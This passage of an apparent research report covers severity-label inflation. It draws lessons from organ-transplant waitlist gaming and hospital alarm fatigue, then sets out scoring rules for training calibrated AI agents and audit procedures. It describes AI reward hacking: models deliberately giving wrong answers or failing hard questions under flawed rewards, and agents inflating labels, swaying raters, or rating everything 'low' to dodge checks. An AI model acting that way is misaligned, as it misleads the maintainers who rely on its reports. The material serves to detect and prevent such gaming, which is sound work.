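The reform replaced this rule with a score calculated from three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate. Higher scores mean sicker patients. The next year, the share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient's score rose from 18.3 to 20.0.

If recipients had needed less intensive care because they were healthier, their scores would have fallen. Snyder also compared areas with one transplant centre to areas where several centres competed for the same livers.

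| | One centre | Several centres |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, year before | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Recipients from intensive care, year after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| Average score of those in intensive care, year before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average score of those in intensive care, year after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

Before the reform, centres with local rivals used intensive care about twice as often, and for less sick patients. Both differences nearly vanished once being in intensive care no longer moved a patient up the list.

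Snyder considers several other explanations. If patients in competitive areas had been sicker, those in intensive care there should have had higher scores before the reform, but their scores were lower. The result also held when Snyder allowed each area its own trend, in case intensive care use was already falling faster in competitive areas. Using the donor's age as a rough measure of liver quality, Snyder found no sign that centres had stopped accepting poor-quality livers, which tend to go to the sickest patients.

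There is strong evidence that centres gamed the list, but weaker evidence that competition made them do it. Areas with several centres differ from others in many ways, and Snyder warns against reading the link as causal. The result for patients' scores is also not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

Surprisingly, the gaming doesn't seem to have sent livers to healthier patients. If it had, the average recipient's score should have risen more in competitive areas after the reform, and it didn't. Snyder attributes this to each centre moving its own sickest patients into intensive care, so that the exaggerations largely offset one another. The old rules also ranked patients within intensive care by a clinical score and then by time spent there. Patients were therefore still sorted when many of them had the top label, unlike reports labelled "critical" that a reader picks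 from at random.

The gaming wasted intensive care beds. It also shows that an expensive signal can fail to separate grave cases from mild ones. In Spence's model, education separates applicants because stronger ones find it easier to get, whereas an intensive care bed presumably costs a centre about as much for a mild case as for a grave one.

An agent rewarded for getting attention would resemble these transplant centres. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in confidence labels, which rose when the agents stood to gain from selection. Stricter label definitions would do little to stop such an agent from inflating its labels if it still chose them itself. The liver reform worked because doctors' decisions no longer affected the ranking.

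### Pumps and exceptions on the heart list

Heart transplant waiting lists had a similar history. *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2004) found that centres facing more competition listed more patients in the most severe category. The link disappeared after 1999, when new rules clarified the criteria.

In October 2018, the US heart transplant system went from three levels of priority to six, with status 1 the most urgent. The new rules gave status 2 to many patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, if they were on a temporary support device such as a balloon pump in the aorta. To predict the effect, Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, reclassified about 1,600 earlier candidates under the new rules. The actual share of new candidates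 in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than predicted. Balloon pumps had become more common, and low-dose drug treatment, which brought less priority, had become much rarer.

*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) tests whether candidates were sicker in the second period by comparing transplant centres with hospitals that had nothing to gain from the new rules. At seven US transplant centres, the share of patients with cardiogenic shock who received a temporary device rose from 25.4% to 42.6%. At seven other hospitals, which were in Canada or did no transplants, it went from 24.5% to 24.1%. A general change in patients or medical practice should have affected both groups.

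The comparison is small, with 384 admissions, and the increase in pump use may have an innocent explanation. A temporary pump keeps a patient alive for a limited time, so it is more useful when a heart is likely to arrive soon. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports that the average wait for high-urgency candidates fell from 71 days to 19 after the change, which may be why doctors used more pumps. The same study found that deaths on the list fell from 19% to 7%. This could mean that less sick patients had entered the top levels, or that fewer patients died because they spent less time waiting.

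The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system, concluded that the pump rule was too loose. According to its *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), balloon pumps accounted for nearly 45% of additions to status 2, and those patients died less often while waiting than other status 2 patients. Centres must now show that they tried drugs first and that the drugs failed to stabilise the patient. The network applied the same requirement to a second type of device to keep listings from shifting to it.

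Doctors can also request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria but seems just as ill as those who do. The patient gets the higher status immediately, and a regional board of transplant specialists reviews the request afterwards. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) examined 32,714 requests in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* and found that the boards approved 96.9% of them. More than a quarter of the 11,508 patients got a heart before the board had received the paperwork.

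Among them were 174 patients whose requests the boards later denied. Ahn and colleagues traced 163 of those hearts and found that the exceptions had put their recipients ahead of 11,374 other candidates. Only 163 of those candidates could have received the hearts, so the larger number exaggerates the harm. Still, the denials came too late to change who received the hearts. Similarly, if a "critical" label blocks a software release before anyone has checked it, a later correction can't undo the delay.

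The approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were justified or that the boards were too lenient. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) compared how fast candidates died or became too sick for a transplant. The table shows these rates as multiples of the rate in status 6.

| Status | Met the criteria | Had an exception |
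|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Exceptions in the top two levels were less urgent than the other cases there, but much more urgent than anyone in the level below. Coemans and colleagues conclude that these exceptions were placed correctly. By this standard, their urgency was overstated by well under one level, and exceptions in statuses 3 and 4 look underrated, if anything.

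However, an average can hide a large minority of inflated cases. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a 50-point score that predicts a candidate's risk of dying on the waitlist. In status 2, 41% of candidates with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19% of those who met the criteria. In status 1, the figures were 33% and 2%.

The gap in status 1 is partly due to how the score is calculated, because most candidates who met the status 1 criteria were on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, and being on that machine raises the score. Hardly any candidates in status 2 were on one, so the gap there is better evidence. Most exception candidates in both levels still scored 40 or more, and Fatma and colleagues accept that many of them needed the exception.

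More exceptions were also to be expected after 2018, because the new rules required proof of shock from some patients who would previously have qualified by their treatment alone. A doctor who seeks the highest possible status for a patient is not necessarily trying to cheat. *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* argues that a physician's first duty is to the patient at the bedside, and that getting that patient a heart quickly fulfils this duty. The patients who lose their place are at other hospitals. An agent working for one customer could likewise inflate its labels to serve that customer, even if it has no false beliefs about the case and does not intend to mislead.

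### Alarms that nobody answers

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate leaves its normal range. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms a day per intensive care patient, and studies in which over 80% of alarms required no action. Staff can become so used to alarms that they respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue.

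Estimates of how many alarms are false vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites rates of 86% to 99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 15.3% were false and 70.8% valid. Much of the difference may come from definitions. If a patient's oxygen level really dips but recovers within seconds, the alarm is valid but nobody needs to act, and some counts may class it as false.

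Nurses do ignore alarms and sometimes switch them off, which can be fatal. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* mentions 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. That total doesn't show how many of the patients died because a nurse had stopped believing the alarms.

A nurse may miss an alarm for lack of time, as well as because false alarms have destroyed trust, which is the usual explanation. At 820 alarms a day for each patient, one sounds every 105 seconds. A nurse who had two patients and spent 30 seconds on each alarm would spend 34 minutes of every hour on alarms, even if every alarm was genuine and the nurse trusted them all.

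If trust is the problem, nurses should respond less when a larger share of the alarms is false, even on a quiet night. If time is the problem, they should respond less when there are more alarms, even if all of them are true. Alarm counts alone can't show which explanation is right, because a monitor that produces more false alarms also produces more alarms overall.

Ignoring an alarm can also be sensible. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless check, a nurse should answer only alarms with more than a 5% chance of being real. The false-alarm rates above imply chances from 0.5% to 14%, so the nurse should ignore an alarm at the low end of that range and answer one at the high end. When an alarm might signal a cardiac arrest, a miss is so much worse that even a 0.5% chance would justify a look, if the nurse has time.

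Removing needless alarms helps whether nurses miss alarms because they lack time or because they have stopped believing them, but it works faster when the problem is time. Suppose 60 alarms sound in an hour, 12 of them matter, and the nurse has time to check 30, chosen at random. The nurse reaches six of the 12 on average. If the hospital removes half of the 48 needless alarms, the nurse reaches ten, without having to trust the monitor more. A nurse who has stopped believing the alarms would first have to notice that they had improved.

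Software maintainers who leave an agent's "critical" findings unread may likewise be short of time or have lost trust in the label. If they are short of time, the agent can help by ranking its findings and sending fewer of them. If they no longer trust the label, a ranking from the same agent won't help much until they have checked enough of its findings to trust the agent again.

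## Training agents to give calibrated labels

Readers who have stopped believing an agent's labels will want evidence that the labels have become accurate. Developers can try to make them accurate by rewarding the agent for stating its true estimate, but some rewards that look fair make exaggeration the agent's best strategy.

### Scores that favour the true estimate

Suppose an agent thinks a finding is real with probability $p$ and reports $q$. The Brier score penalizes the agent by the squared distance between its report and the outcome, which is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one. The expected penalty is

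$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent does best by reporting $q=p$, which makes the other term zero. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Penalizing the plain distance seems just as fair, but the expected penalty is then

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+(1-2p)q$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one end. The agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100% if $p$ is above 50% and 0% if $p$ is below 50%. Here are the expected penalties for an agent that believes 70%.

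| Report | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The logarithmic score is another proper rule, under which an agent that states confidence $q$ receives $\ln q$ if the claim is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong claim is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The Brier score stops being proper if the developer multiplies the penalty for one outcome, as the hospital did when it weighted missed emergencies ten times as heavily.

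### Ordered levels

Severity has more than two levels, and rating a medium flaw "critical" is a worse mistake than rating it "high". The ranked probability score takes this into account. The agent states a probability for each of the four levels, and its penalty is

$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{3}(F_k-O_k)^2$$

where $F_k$ is the stated probability that the flaw is at level $k$ or below, and $O_k$ is 1 if that turns out to be true and 0 otherwise. Each term is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the flaw is medium or lower. Since honesty minimizes every term, it also minimizes the sum.

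Suppose two agents rate a flaw that turns out to be medium.

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Agent B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.62 |

Both agents gave the right level 30%, but B put half its probability two levels too high and pays more for it.

Inflation increases the expected penalty under this score. An agent whose beliefs are 20% low, 50% medium, 20% high and 10% critical has an expected penalty of 0.46 if it reports them accurately. Moving each probability up one level, while leaving the critical 10% where it is, raises the expected penalty to 0.79. Reporting "critical" with certainty raises it to 1.80.

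If the agent may give only one label, the ranked score penalizes it by the number of levels it is off, so its best answer is the median of its beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 40% to low, 15% to medium, 20% to high and 25% to critical. Its best answer is "medium" under the ranked score but "low" under a reward for exact matches.

The training studies below all score claims as either right or wrong. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training on the ranked score improves severity labels.

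### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

An agent usually chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If its only reward is a Brier score, it can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

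*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding one point for a right answer. If the agent reports confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. An agent that reports its true confidence, $p$, earns $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the agent earns the most by giving its best answer with an honest confidence label.

The two parts of the reward need the right balance. If the Brier part counts double, an honest agent with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p^2-p$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. A deliberate mistake reported at 0% confidence earns zero. The agent therefore earns more by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions that require combining several documents, after removing some of the documents. The table shows the model's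 accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The double weight did the most relative damage on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. It did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems, so models don't always learn to exploit the loophole.

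The balanced reward also has a meaning for readers. Kalai and colleagues proposed giving an agent one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. Tan and colleagues show that averaging such rewards over many thresholds produces a proper score. With a weight of $2(1-t)$ on each threshold, for example, a stated confidence of $c$ earns

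$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2$$

if the answer is right, and loses $\int_0^c 2t\,dt=c^2$ if it is wrong. This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. It trains the agent as if it served readers with every possible threshold, including both the ward that acts at 5% and the clinic that waits until 20%.

An agent does best under any proper score by reporting its true estimate, but some proper scores penalize overstating confidence by 20 points more than understating it by 20. This difference wouldn't matter to a perfect learner, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on scores that were lenient towards overconfidence generally ended up more overconfident. A developer worried about inflation could therefore choose a proper score that is stricter on overconfidence.

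### Three methods and a change of domain

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer a question, discuss its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They compared it with a copy trained only to answer correctly. On questions like those in training, the expected calibration error was 37 percentage points for the copy and 3 points for the calibrated model, while accuracy was about the same, at 63% and 62%. The copy got 37% of the questions wrong, so a 37-point error is what one would expect if it was nearly always close to 100% sure.

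Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary copy to discuss its uncertainty reduced its error only from 37 points to 34. Removing that discussion from the calibrated model's answers raised its error from 3 points to 9.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score and closed the loophole in another way. The model writes its answer first, and the training changes only how it then chooses the confidence label, so it can't gain by answering badly.

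*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use reinforcement learning. A language model assigns a probability to each number it might write next. The method takes these probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 100, uses them to calculate the average Brier penalty, and fine-tunes the model to reduce that average. Training needed 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

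The table shows calibration error in percentage points before and after training. For Damani and colleagues, "before" means the copy trained only to answer correctly.

| Study and model | Trained on | Similar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-document questions | 37 → 3 | 46 → 21 |
| | Mathematics | 26 → 10 | 49 → 25 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Trivia | 35 → 2 | Medical exams: 45 → 11 |
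| | | | Common sense: 28 → 29 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-document questions | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-document questions | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 |

Calibration only partly carries over to new domains. Training nearly always improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining error was mostly between 11 and 29 points. A model's excellent results on familiar questions are therefore not a reliable guide to how far its labels can be trusted elsewhere. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to estimate confidence from the model's internal state. Its error was 2 points on trivia, 21 on medical exams and 48 on common sense.

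Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to state its confidence as a percentage, and this also improved its verbal labels. When they asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, a right answer had a higher label than a wrong one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 57% before training and 50% by chance. They also trained the model to rate GPT-4o's answers. The trained model's average calibration error was 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o's own ratings. A company could therefore use a second model to add better confidence labels to an agent it can't retrain.

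### Agents that work through many steps

An agent that searches code or investigates a fault may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes calibration at each step from calibration over the whole task, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. If a task has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and all of them must succeed, the task succeeds only about 36% of the time.

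*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three ways to summarize an agent's confidence over a task with several steps: use the last step's figure, the average or the lowest. If the agent reports 95% confidence for each step on its own, all three give 95% for the whole task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the record of the whole task.

Calibration also depends on the agent's tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. Its average confidence in its wrong answers to one set of factual questions was 88% without web search and 95% after training with it. For a set of mathematics problems, it was 97% without tools and 89% after training to run code. Search results can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas a program that fails is hard to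 overlook. By the same reasoning, a security agent that has run an attack should give better confidence labels than one that has only read about similar flaws.

Xuan and colleagues then rewarded search agents for both accuracy and calibration, which reduced calibration error by up to 68%. Under their preferred reward, even the least confident right answer scores higher than any wrong one. This reward weights confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and it is a proper score only if the two weights are equal. Unequal weights shift the best confidence to report away from the agent's actual confidence, just as unequal penalties for missed emergencies distort the best label.

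In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. The agent worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation and succeeded in about 20% of attempts. It made six attempts at each training task, and the training compared its confidence at each step with the final result.

| | Before training | After training, four versions of the reward |
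|---|---|---|
| Calibration error over all steps | 42 points | 5 to 12 points |
| Average confidence over all steps | 48% | 8% to 16% |
| Success of the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

Much of the fall in calibration error came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts contained more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always put its chance of success at 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error.

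The last row of the table shows that the agent also became better at something more useful, recognizing early which tasks it would fail. It did not measurably improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second simulated environment, such an improvement appeared during the first three steps but not over the whole task. A user could therefore rely on such an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give it, but could hardly use it to choose between two finished attempts.

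In a separate test on recorded shopping tasks, Hathidara compared six forms of the reward, and the plain-distance penalty did about as well as the proper scores. But the test measured only whether successful attempts received higher confidence than failed ones, which can be true even when the confidence numbers are exaggerated.

These studies used small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The methods may work better or worse on the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

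### Teaching an agent when to escalate

Training can also teach an agent how to act on a probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take an accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the chance of error by its cost and compare the result with the cost of asking a human. The examples covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals and toxic comments, with errors costing 2 to 50 times as much as asking a human.

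The model then made the right choice in all but one test case, where acting and escalating had the same expected cost. The test sets included film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two sets they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the missing figure, usually between 75% and 85%. If an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the agent should act only when its accuracy is above 98%, so any guess in that range leads it to escalate. If an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%. The guesses then tended to favour acting, and only 48% to 68% of choices were right. The fine-tuning had taught the model a decision rule but not how accurate it was, so it would also need calibration training or a measured accuracy figure.

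### Severity labels seldom meet an outcome

A program can check a trivia answer, but a severity label is harder to verify. If an agent labels a flaw "critical" and the owner fixes it the same day, nobody learns how much harm the flaw would have done. Developers therefore have to train severity labels on a substitute for actual harm, and each substitute brings its own bias.

| Training target | What the label learns to predict | Main biases |
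|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | What experts would say | Shared habits, such as assuming the worst case |
| Maintainers' final ratings | What the project will decide | Local rules, and missing ratings for findings nobody has got round to |
| Later exploitation or death | Harm that happened and that somebody noticed | Harm that people prevented or never detected |
| Hospital admission or treatment | The care a patient receives | Care that the label itself prompted |

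Expert ratings are the easiest target to collect. When experts disagree, training on the majority's choice teaches the agent a certainty that the experts don't have. A developer could instead train on each expert's rating separately. An agent trained this way with the ranked probability score does best by reporting the share of experts who would choose each level. A label of "30% critical" would then mean that three experts in ten would call the flaw critical, which is well defined even if it doesn't predict harm.

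Published ratings can also contain the error that training should remove. For example, one flaw in Feng and colleagues' study is a missing password check on e-mail changes. Huntr's score for this flaw counts an account takeover that the reporter never claimed. A model trained on that score would learn to rate flaws by harm that they only make possible.

Maintainers know their own software, so their final ratings are a suitable training target for an agent that works on a single project. But if they see the agent's label first, they may partly copy it, and training would then reward the agent for influencing them. To prevent this, maintainers would have to rate at least some findings without seeing the label.

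Real harm can be a misleading training target, however objective it seems, because people act on labels and so change the outcome. Suppose 100 serious security flaws each have a 40% chance of being exploited if nobody fixes them. The agent labels them "critical", owners fix 95 in time, and attackers exploit about two of the other five. Another 100 flaws each have a 5% chance of being exploited. The agent labels them "medium", nobody hurries to fix them, and attackers exploit about five. An agent trained on these results would learn that the second group is more dangerous. If it then lowered its labels for the first group and owners stopped hurrying, attackers would exploit about 40 of those flaws.

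Training only on flaws that nobody fixed in time would give the right figure here, two in five, or 40%. This works only if the unfixed flaws resemble the rest. Owners may have left them alone because they knew attackers couldn't reach them.

In hospitals, acting on a label can also change the outcome used to check it. Sax and colleagues judged triage levels by the treatment patients received. By that measure, a patient saved by quick treatment still counts as urgent, but an inflated rating can look accurate because it prompted extra tests. If the target were death instead, an accurate rating could look inflated because the treatment it prompted saved the patient.

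Feedback is often incomplete as well. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that sends a message to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been right if it wasn't. Reinforcement learning can work with such partial feedback. A developer who knows the right label can instead train directly on a proper score. For severity labels, maintainers also tend to check findings labelled "critical" and leave those labelled "low". If the developer penalises an agent only for labels that somebody checks, the agent can avoid penalties by rating everything "low". The developer would therefore also need checks on a random sample of findings labelled "low".

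### Changes that need no training

Having a program calculate the CVSS score removes arithmetic errors from severity labels, though the agent can still misread the flaw.

Allowing "undetermined" as an answer lets an agent show which facts are missing. Suppose a flaw in a library would cause a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the report doesn't mention who can call the faulty function. The score is 9.8 if an attacker can reach it over the internet and 8.4 if the attacker must already have access to the machine. The agent can report both scores and the fact that would decide between them, instead of choosing "critical". Somebody still has to set a rule for such cases. When Feng and colleagues also asked for a best estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 assumed network access for one library and local access for another.

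A third change is to separate the harm a reporter claims from the harm a test has demonstrated. Feng and colleagues designed a form with separate fields for the affected component, the entry point, the conditions an attack needs, the capability the attacker gains and the effect the test produced. Another field quotes the reporter's claims about further consequences, and the model is supposed to ignore those claims when scoring. The form also lists which facts are missing for each CVSS question.

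They tried the form on four reports. A model that hadn't seen the published scores filled it in, and two Claude models scored both the original text and the form. For the e-mail flaw, Opus scored the original text 6.1 and the form 4.2. When scoring the form, Opus still mentioned a possible account takeover but no longer rated the losses as high. The form's wording mattered, since an earlier version noting that the reporter had not claimed a takeover led to a score of 2.4.

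A lower score isn't always more accurate. Opus's score for a code-injection flaw in a library fell from 9.8 to 7.8 because the form described a local caller, but the published scores were 9.4 and 9.8. The weaker model, Haiku 5.5, scored a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files too low. The test had only created a new file, so Haiku counted little more than that and gave 4.0. Four reports can show how such a form changes a model's reasoning, but not whether it makes scores more accurate on average.

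Feng and colleagues warn that a reporter whose bounty depends on severity can overstate the attacker's capability in the form field that determines the score. An agent trained to get high scores could learn to do the same. A false entry is easier to check than a vague warning, because a maintainer can test a specific claim, such as that the attacker needs no account. Feng and colleagues recommend sending a report to a human if its high or critical score depends on a chain of further attacks, on damage crossing a security boundary or on missing facts.

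## How to audit an agent's labels for inflation

An organisation that buys an agent usually can't see how the developer trained it, but it can check for inflation by having people re-rate some of the agent's findings. The result depends heavily on which findings they re-rate. If they re-rate only the findings labelled "critical", an agent that doesn't inflate its labels can look as bad as one that does.

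### A procedure

1. Write down the reference standard before looking at any results: who re-rates the findings, on which scale, and what they should assume when facts are missing. Decide too whether a false finding counts as severity zero or drops out.
2. Once the agent has finished labelling, draw a random sample from every level, including "low".
3. Give the sample to at least two qualified raters who can't see the agent's labels or each other's.
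4. Report the average signed error, a table of the agent's labels against the raters', and how often the raters disagreed among themselves.
5. Repeat all this after each change of model or prompt.

Raters may still see the agent's label when the severity field is hidden, because the label can also appear in a finding's title or text. On Anthropic's dashboard, one finding's title begins "Critical Vulnerability (CVSS 9.1)" and another's begins "[SECURITY: critical]". Someone has to remove such words before raters get the findings.

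*Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that Elastic, a search and security software company, built to triage reports sent to its bug bounty programme. Early versions adopted the report's wording without checking it in over 30% of analyses. A second AI reviewer now scores each flaw before it sees the first reviewer's score. Elastic thinks human analysts are prone to the same error.

### Why the top labels aren't enough

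Suppose 200 of 1,000 findings deserve "high", and an agent gives that label to 120 of them and to 80 of the other 800. It has used "high" 200 times, as often as it should, so its inflation is zero. But raters who check only its "high" findings will confirm just 60% of them.

Two very different agents would get the same 60%.

| | Truly high, labelled "high" | Others labelled "high" | Confirmed | Truly high among the rest | Inflation, in steps |
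|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy agent | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0 |
| Inflating agent | 180 | 120 | 60% | 20 of 700 (3%) | +0.10 |
| Understating agent | 60 | 40 | 60% | 140 of 900 (16%) | −0.10 |

The agents also differ in how often they use "high", but an auditor can't interpret that difference without knowing how many findings deserve the label. To find out, the raters have to check some of the findings that each agent rated lower.

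Reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the high and critical Mythos ratings they had checked by May, but this figure has the same weakness. Anthropic had 6,202 findings with those ratings and 16,817 with lower ones. If the 62.4% holds for all 6,202, about 2,330 of them didn't deserve their rating. Mythos then used the top two labels too often overall if fewer than 2,330 of the lower-rated findings, or 14%, deserved one of them, and too rarely if more did. Re-rating a random 200 of the lower-rated findings would probably show which is true, unless the true share is within about five percentage points of 14%.

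That calculation treats the reviewed findings as typical of all 6,202. Echo warned that the findings sent for review were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If reviewers got the best candidates first, fewer of the remaining high ratings will be correct, and the break-even share is above 14%.

Echo's 27 flaws with CVE numbers seem to be better evidence, because Mythos rated the flaw too high in 13 of its 14 disagreements with the second rating. Under a sign test, a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about twice in a thousand tries.

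But a fair coin is the wrong comparison for the eight flaws Mythos rated critical, because a critical rating can be too high but not too low. Seven of those eight ratings came down. Among the other 19 flaws, six ratings were too high and one was too low. Seven flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so chance could explain the result. The sample is also small and covers only published flaws. Mythos overrated 48% of the 27 flaws, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 31% to 66%.

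### Reading a full sample

Suppose an agent has labelled 10,000 findings and raters re-rate 100 at each level.

| Agent's label | Findings | Raters say critical | High | Medium | Low | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | +0.60 |
| High | 1,500 | 5 | 60 | 35 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 0 | 15 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| Low | 5,000 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 83 | −0.20 |

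The average of the four errors, weighted by the number of findings at each level, is −0.025, with a margin of error of about 0.06. This agent doesn't inflate its labels overall, even though only half of its "critical" labels are right. The unweighted average is +0.175, which wrongly suggests inflation because it counts the "critical" and "low" levels equally, although there are ten times as many "low" findings.

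The agent's labels are still noisy. A team that handles only the top two levels will miss about 450 serious findings labelled "medium" and 150 labelled "low". The average error doesn't show these misses, so the report needs the whole table.

The sample can also correct the agent's totals. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the agent put finding $i$ in the top two levels and 0 otherwise, let $h_i$ be the raters' answer to the same question, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance that finding $i$ had of entering the sample $S$. The corrected number of serious findings is

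$$\sum_i m_i+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{h_i-m_i}{\pi_i}$$

A "low" finding had a 1 in 50 chance of being sampled, so each correction to one counts 50 times. The agent put 2,000 findings in the top two levels. The corrections subtract 50 for "critical" findings and 525 for "high" ones, and add 450 for "medium" and 150 for "low", for an estimate of 2,025. Over many such samples, the estimates would average to the total the raters would have given for all 10,000 findings. Each error enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and is then divided by $\pi_i$, so on average it counts in full.

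Yue and Vance use this kind of correction in Threadsafe, a method they developed for their study of toxic comments. They prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever the labelling model does, even if it has access to the human answers and produces labels that would mislead the audit. A bad model only widens the margin of error. The proof requires the auditor to sample at random, with a known probability of selecting each item. It also takes the human labels as given, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent sways the raters.

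Threadsafe sends people more of the comments that most affect the answer and whose human labels are hardest to predict. In simulated audits with as few as 250 human labels, its 95% intervals for trends contained the human answer as often as they should. In the worst case, the intervals from one rival method that samples evenly contained it in only 55% of audits. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity that Haiku had reported for deeper replies.

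The method corrects totals, averages and trends, but not individual labels. If the agent marks a dangerous flaw "low" and the flaw isn't in the sample, its label stays "low".

Yue and Vance also show why two easier checks fail. The first measures how well the agent agrees with people overall, often using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A model with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level of reply to a rise of 1.65. The human labels showed a fall of 0.12. The second check measures the model's overall error rates and adjusts for them. This more than doubled Haiku's false rise, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because the adjustment assumes that errors are equally common everywhere, but Haiku's false alarms were more common in deep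 replies.

### When the raters disagree

Experts also disagree with each other about severity. Huntr's and NVD's scores differed by 0.4 to 4.6 points on three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely, and *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) mentions a flaw that NVD scored 8.8 and the security company Snyk scored 5.5. An agent's developer may therefore object that a gap between the agent and a rater proves nothing.

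Such disagreement limits how often an agent can match a rater, but it has less effect on the average error. If two raters differ on many findings but neither is stricter overall, their differences largely cancel out, and an agent that averages half a step above both is inflating. Disagreement matters more when one rater is consistently stricter. Across Feng and colleagues' four reports, Huntr's scores averaged 1.2 points higher than NVD's, almost entirely because of the e-mail flaw. An agent's scores could be too high by NVD's standard and too low by Huntr's.

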